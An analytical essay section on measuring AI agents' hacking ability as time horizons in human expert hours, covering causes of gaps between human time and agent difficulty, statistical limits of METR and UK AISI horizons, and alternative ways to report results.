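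If two models score equally on short tasks but perform differently on a long attack, that suggests long attacks require some further ability. But AISI warns that a stall doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for that step or had lost track of the attack. An experimenter could test this by starting a fresh agent at the step where the first one stalled, with an accurate summary of everything found so far. If the fresh agent completes that step, the model had the skill.

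### What probably causes the gaps

These experiments support some of the causes better than others. In the table, "harder" and "easier" mean harder or easier for an agent than the human solve time predicts.

| Possible cause | Effect for the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tokens or too little money | Harder | Tested by changing the limit on the same tasks |
| Refusals | Harder | Observed directly; the before-and-after comparison had other differences |
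| Missing or awkward tools | Harder | Tested for a few tools, with very different effects |
| Choosing where to look | Harder | Tested on agents, but without human times |
| Keeping track of a long attack | Harder | One small experiment on planning; otherwise conjecture |
| Fast reading and typing | Easier | Conjecture |
| Cheap trial and error | Easier | Conjecture, with some supporting examples |

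Some failures come mostly from the test, and an evaluator can reduce them by raising the budget, checking for refusals and supplying better tools. Difficulty in choosing where to look and keeping track of an attack comes more from the task, although a scaffold that kept a list of leads might help with both.

The causes that make tasks easier for agents have been tested much less. A person's two hours on a challenge may include 90 minutes of reading documentation and typing commands, which take an agent a few minutes. If only the remaining half hour is hard for the agent, the challenge will be about as difficult for it as a 30-minute task, which is two doublings shorter. In one of the challenges by Wiz Research and Irregular, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the public documentation of a web application, worked out how its parts fitted together and got the flag in 23 steps. In another, an agent recognized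 the software behind a website from the format of an error message and needed only six steps. Both tasks could take a person much longer, but Wiz Research and Irregular don't report the tester's times.

Trial and error is also cheap for an agent. DeepSeek v4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls per Cybench attempt, seven times as many as GPT-5.5, and was still solving challenges after more than 800 calls. Its average cost per solved challenge was $1.45. A person who took one minute per step would need over 13 hours for 800 steps. This advantage should be largest when each attempt gives a clear result and smallest when a failed attempt reveals nothing, as Peters also suggested about feedback.

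An evaluator could test the effect of reading by making two versions of a challenge, identical except that the second has several times as much documentation to search. People would take longer on the second version. If agents solved both equally often, the extra reading would not have made the challenge harder for them. The same design could test typing, by requiring many routine commands in the second version, or scope, by hiding the vulnerable system among several harmless ones. Different people would have to attempt each version, so that nobody already knew the answer.

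## What a single scale in human hours can express

Evaluators would still have to decide what to publish even if they knew the cause of every difficulty gap. UK AISI, Lyptus Research and METR each summarize an agent's results as a time horizon. Most of the disagreement about this practice is about how readers can safely use that figure.

### The case for hours

Peters writes that a horizon plot is meant to be legible and can't give a definitive verdict on risk. A policymaker who hears that models can do a six-minute hacking task half the time knows roughly what that means, and can ask what it would take for them to carry out an hour-long or day-long intrusion. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes a similar case for software in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra thinks human time is the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

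Human time is a simple unit, but a result stated in it can still mislead if its conditions are left out. UK AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task, provided the tasks resemble those in UK AISI's suite. A headline could easily include the 16 minutes but omit the success rate, the token budget and the requirement that the tasks be similar. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review said that people often misread METR's original plot because its measures are complex.

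Horizons also allow comparison over time, and many errors in the human times have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's software data, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. For hacking, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

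However, UK AISI's estimate had been eight months in November 2025, three months earlier, so updating the analysis changed the trend far more than dropping any one model did. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether the times for harder tasks came from more skilled people, which would bias the trend. Security competitions probably have this bias, because often only strong teams finish the hardest challenges. Suppose agents progress from six-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks, a gain of 6.3 doublings. If the people who set the times for the long tasks were five times as fast as those who set them for the short ones, the recorded gain would be only four doublings, and progress would look slower than it was.

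The last argument for the scale is that an average can be right even when many individual tasks are out of order. In March 2026, METR thought that letting AI difficulty differ from human time was fairly unlikely to move its horizons outside their margins of error. Nguyen and Fithian later tried this, and METR's guess was mostly right, at least for software. The predictions for the strongest AIs were nearly the same, but for some AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

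### Two agents with the same horizon

A single number can hide very different skills, which is the biggest problem with using it to judge risk. Suppose two agents, A and B, each attempt ten cryptography and ten reverse engineering challenges at each of three lengths.

| Human solve time | A, cryptography | A, reverse engineering | B, cryptography | B, reverse engineering | Total for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
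| 15 minutes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| 1 hour | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Both agents have a 50% horizon of one hour. Suppose these scores are the agents' true chances of success, and a company wants to know which agent is more likely to break into its product. If the attack requires one hour-long step of each kind, A always fails, and B succeeds a quarter of the time if its results on the two steps are independent. If either step is enough by itself, A always succeeds and B succeeds three-quarters of the time. The company can't tell from the horizon which agent is more likely to break in, because that depends on the product's weaknesses.

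Real agents are rarely this lopsided, and the *SecProbe* results suggest that a single number is a fair guide to which agent is better overall. But when a decision depends on one skill, even a handful of tasks that test it may be more useful than the horizon. If an agent solves none of ten such tasks, its true success rate is unlikely to be above about 31%. A score of five out of ten is much less precise, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

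The choice of 50% also matters. Thomas Kwa points out in a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) that some work isn't worth handing to an AI unless it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Many attackers, by contrast, can tolerate frequent failure. An agent with a 10% chance against each of 20 unrelated targets has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one.

If the success curve for hacking tasks had the slope METR usually finds for software tasks, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 10% chance of success on tasks that take an expert nearly 13 hours. This figure is rough because, according to METR's note, the curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately. But a defender who assumes the agent can't do tasks above its 50% horizon could badly underestimate an attacker who has many targets.

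### Five questions for a security horizon

Nguyen and Fithian use "capability anchoring" to mean expressing an AI's ability in an outside unit that people understand. They give five questions for judging whether such a measure is valid. They assume favorable answers to the first three, which concern the tasks, the statistical model and the human times, and test the other two on METR's software suite. For security, much of the difficulty lies in those three assumptions.

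The tasks only partly represent the real work. UK AISI says that its narrow suite covers some of the capabilities needed for real attacks, and nobody defends the networks in its ranges. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do than to what someone who knows the job well could do. This difference matters less for hacking than for office work, since an outside attacker usually starts without inside knowledge.

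A single ability score for each agent and a single difficulty score for each task seem to be enough for ranking agents. They are less adequate for predicting a particular result, because some agents reliably solve or fail particular tasks for reasons that the two scores don't capture. Similarly, the category averages in the campus contest did not indicate how badly agents would do on one of the cryptography challenges.

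A single scale in human hours is weakest in how it defines and measures human time. The time recorded for a task may be a champion team's first solve, the median among those who finished, or a specialist's guess. Because these definitions differ, horizons from different security studies are not directly comparable, even though all are given in hours. UK AISI has the advantage of using one definition throughout its suite, but most of its times are still estimates.

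Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time should explain at least half the variation in AI difficulty, which means an R² of 0.5 or a correlation of about 0.71. The security results come close but fall short. The 13 Cybench challenges in the BRIDGE study had an R² of 0.45, and *AIRTBench* found a rank correlation of 0.59 between average human hours and agent success. These measures aren't quite the same as Nguyen and Fithian's, and both figures are rough because the Cybench sample is small and the *AIRTBench* hours include breaks. A suite with tasks ranging from seconds to days would probably meet the standard, but a single competition might not.

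The same increase in human time doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale for software tasks, because the curve of AI success against human time is flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Nobody has published a similar curve for hacking, so a sixfold increase from ten minutes to an hour may be a much bigger or smaller advance than one from an hour to six hours.

### How much the hours add

The R² of 0.996 that Nguyen and Fithian found between METR's horizons and a plain ability score raises an obvious question about what the human times contribute. They had rescaled the ability scores into minutes with a simple formula:

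minutes = 2^(u + v × ability)

Nguyen and Fithian chose a single u and v to best match METR's horizons across all the frontier AIs. The rescaled abilities were visibly closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were, even though their horizons used the fitted curve between human time and AI difficulty. If METR's horizons have a standard deviation of about four doublings, an R² of 0.996 means the rescaled abilities typically differ from them by a quarter of a doubling, or less than 20%.

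The two sets of figures match because METR assumes a straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human time. An AI's horizon then depends on its results across the whole suite, while the bend affects only tasks in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the match wasn't guaranteed. The figures would have differed if the true relationship had been further from a straight line.

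An analyst could therefore have got almost the same ranking of the AIs, and the same relative distances between them, from an ability score. Converting that score to hours requires u and v, which set the level of ability that counts as one hour and how much more it takes to reach two. Comparing two hacking agents doesn't require these numbers, but judging whether an agent could carry out a day-long intrusion requires both, and few long hacking tasks have measured human times from which to estimate them.

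#### Exponential hours

Hours can also exaggerate the latest advance. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take humans about five hours, and that for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the figure was about 12 hours. Measured in hours, that gain of seven is larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings, which is large but not absurd.

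The exponential growth in agents' horizons comes partly from measuring them in human time. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, they cover about 17 doublings, and each doubling of an agent's horizon adds about six percentage points to its overall score. If an agent's score rises by six points every few months, its horizon therefore grows exponentially. Ratios between human times can also exaggerate differences in ability. METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same chores, but few people would conclude that the staff were 18 times as capable.

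One argument for the scale is that hours matter in themselves. An attacker who saves 12 hours of expert labor gains more than one who saves five, whatever that implies about the agent's ability. An ability score doesn't have natural units either. Its spacing depends on the assumption that success follows a logistic curve, and another S-shaped curve might fit about as well but put the models at different distances from each other. Both scales work well for ranking models, but neither can establish how many times better one model is than another.

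### When longer tasks are hardly harder

The link between length and difficulty can vary greatly between fields. In July 2025, Kwa and Cheng of METR looked at questions about videos, where models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. To check whether this was because long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage, they ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant parts. The success rate fell by only about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the true effect could have been zero.

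This result is based on video length, not human time. Video length may be a poor guide to how long a person takes to answer a question, because they can skip through a long video. Kwa and Cheng couldn't find human times to compare. They suspect that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. The same might be true of a hacking challenge that is long only because the solver has to read a large log file.

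Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* because they asked how long the work takes people. They gave 41 language models written tasks from across the American economy, with more than 12,000 examples. Workers with experience of each job reported how long the task would take and rated the models' answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

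Overall, 60% of answers met this standard. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that were ten times as long. On METR's usual software slope, the same difference in length would lower it from 60% to 17%. In about half of the job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relationship between task length and success in one kind of work can't be applied to another.

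With a slope this flat, a small gain in success rate looks much more dramatic when expressed in hours. On the fitted curve, the chance of success drops to 50% only at about 100 hours. Raising the success rate on a 90-minute task from 60% to 70% is equivalent to multiplying the horizon by about 43. For the same progress, Mertens and colleagues report both that the average failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years and that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months.

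Some of the flatness may come from the method. The workers estimated the times, and errors in those estimates would weaken the relationship. Mertens and colleagues also used GPT-4 to select tasks where AI was likely to save time, which probably removed some that are hard for models. But these effects seem unlikely to explain why the slope is more than seven times flatter than METR's.

Hacking probably has a steeper slope than office work, because an exploit often needs many steps that depend on each other, and one mistake can ruin it. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the number of such steps may determine the slope. But this doesn't establish that hacking has the software slope of 0.6, so any calculation that uses it, including the 13-hour figure above, is only an illustration.

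### The limits METR accepts

METR treats time horizons more cautiously than much of the discussion around them does. In the January note, Kwa gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Part of the problem is a shortage of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 critique, points out that frontier models moved through the one-to-four-hour range that year, where METR had only 14 tasks. Kwa concedes that the small number of tasks was acceptable at first but was becoming a problem. METR's horizons draw on results at every length, so they don't depend on those 14 tasks alone, but the tasks near a model's limit affect them most. UK AISI faces the same shortage because the newest models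 have already saturated its six longest hacking tasks.

The figure also depends on how METR treats failed human attempts, which it leaves out of its times because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler took them into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Kwa accepts that such conventions could change a horizon by more than a quarter and thinks consistency is what matters. Consistency is a good defense of a trend within one suite, but it doesn't help a reader compare METR's hours with those from a hacking competition.

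Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. It puts Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Kwa still stands by the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, and considers it much more important than the exact horizon of any one model. By that standard, the 3.1 hours that Lyptus reported for GPT-5.3 Codex shows little more than that its horizon is hours rather than minutes.

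By November 2026, METR was using longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, where a program can check the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

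This split matters for hacking because a program can easily check a CTF flag, so AI companies can train models on CTF challenges. Parts of a real intrusion, such as deciding which of a hundred strange results to spend another day on, are much more like METR's judgment tasks. An agent could have a long time horizon on CTF challenges and a much shorter one on this kind of work, even if both take an expert the same time.

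### Other ways to report the results

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between a single number and a list of every task.

| What to publish | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| An ability score without human units | Needs no human times and can combine many tests | Means little to an outsider |
| Success rates at several human times | Shows flat stretches and ceilings | Still depends on the human times and hides differences in skill |
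| Separate results for each skill | Helps with decisions that depend on one skill | Leaves few tasks, and so wide margins of error, for each skill |
| A horizon with its difficulty gaps | Keeps the familiar unit and shows how far single tasks stray from it | Needs a good human time and an AI difficulty for each task |

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one ability scale. A security version could draw on Cybench, *CWE-bench* and private suites without timing any people, as long as enough agents had been tested on more than one of them. It would suit a researcher tracking progress, but a minister who learned that an agent had gone from 140 to 150 would need the change explained, probably with examples of tasks.

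Reporting success rates by human time is the easiest improvement, because any evaluator who can calculate a horizon already has the data. Nguyen and Fithian plot each AI's chance of success at fixed human times, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. When the lines for two human times are close together, human time does little to predict which tasks in that range an AI can do. A table of observed success rates would also have shown that the newest models solved all of UK AISI's longest tasks, so readers would not have mistaken an extrapolated horizon for a measured one.

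Separate results for each skill would have distinguished agents A and B, but they would be less precise than a single overall score. If UK AISI divided its 95 tasks equally among five skills, each skill would have 19 tasks, and a score of about 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points either way. Splitting each skill's tasks by human time as well would leave only a few in each group.

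Publishing a horizon with its difficulty gaps would keep the unit that policymakers like. An evaluator might report a horizon of three hours and add that the typical gap is two doublings. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about a third of three-hour tasks would be easier for the agent than a typical 45-minute task or harder than a typical 12-hour one. The evaluator could also say which types of task have the largest gaps in each direction. None of this would require publishing the tasks, which matters for institutes that keep their suites private to keep the answers out of training data.
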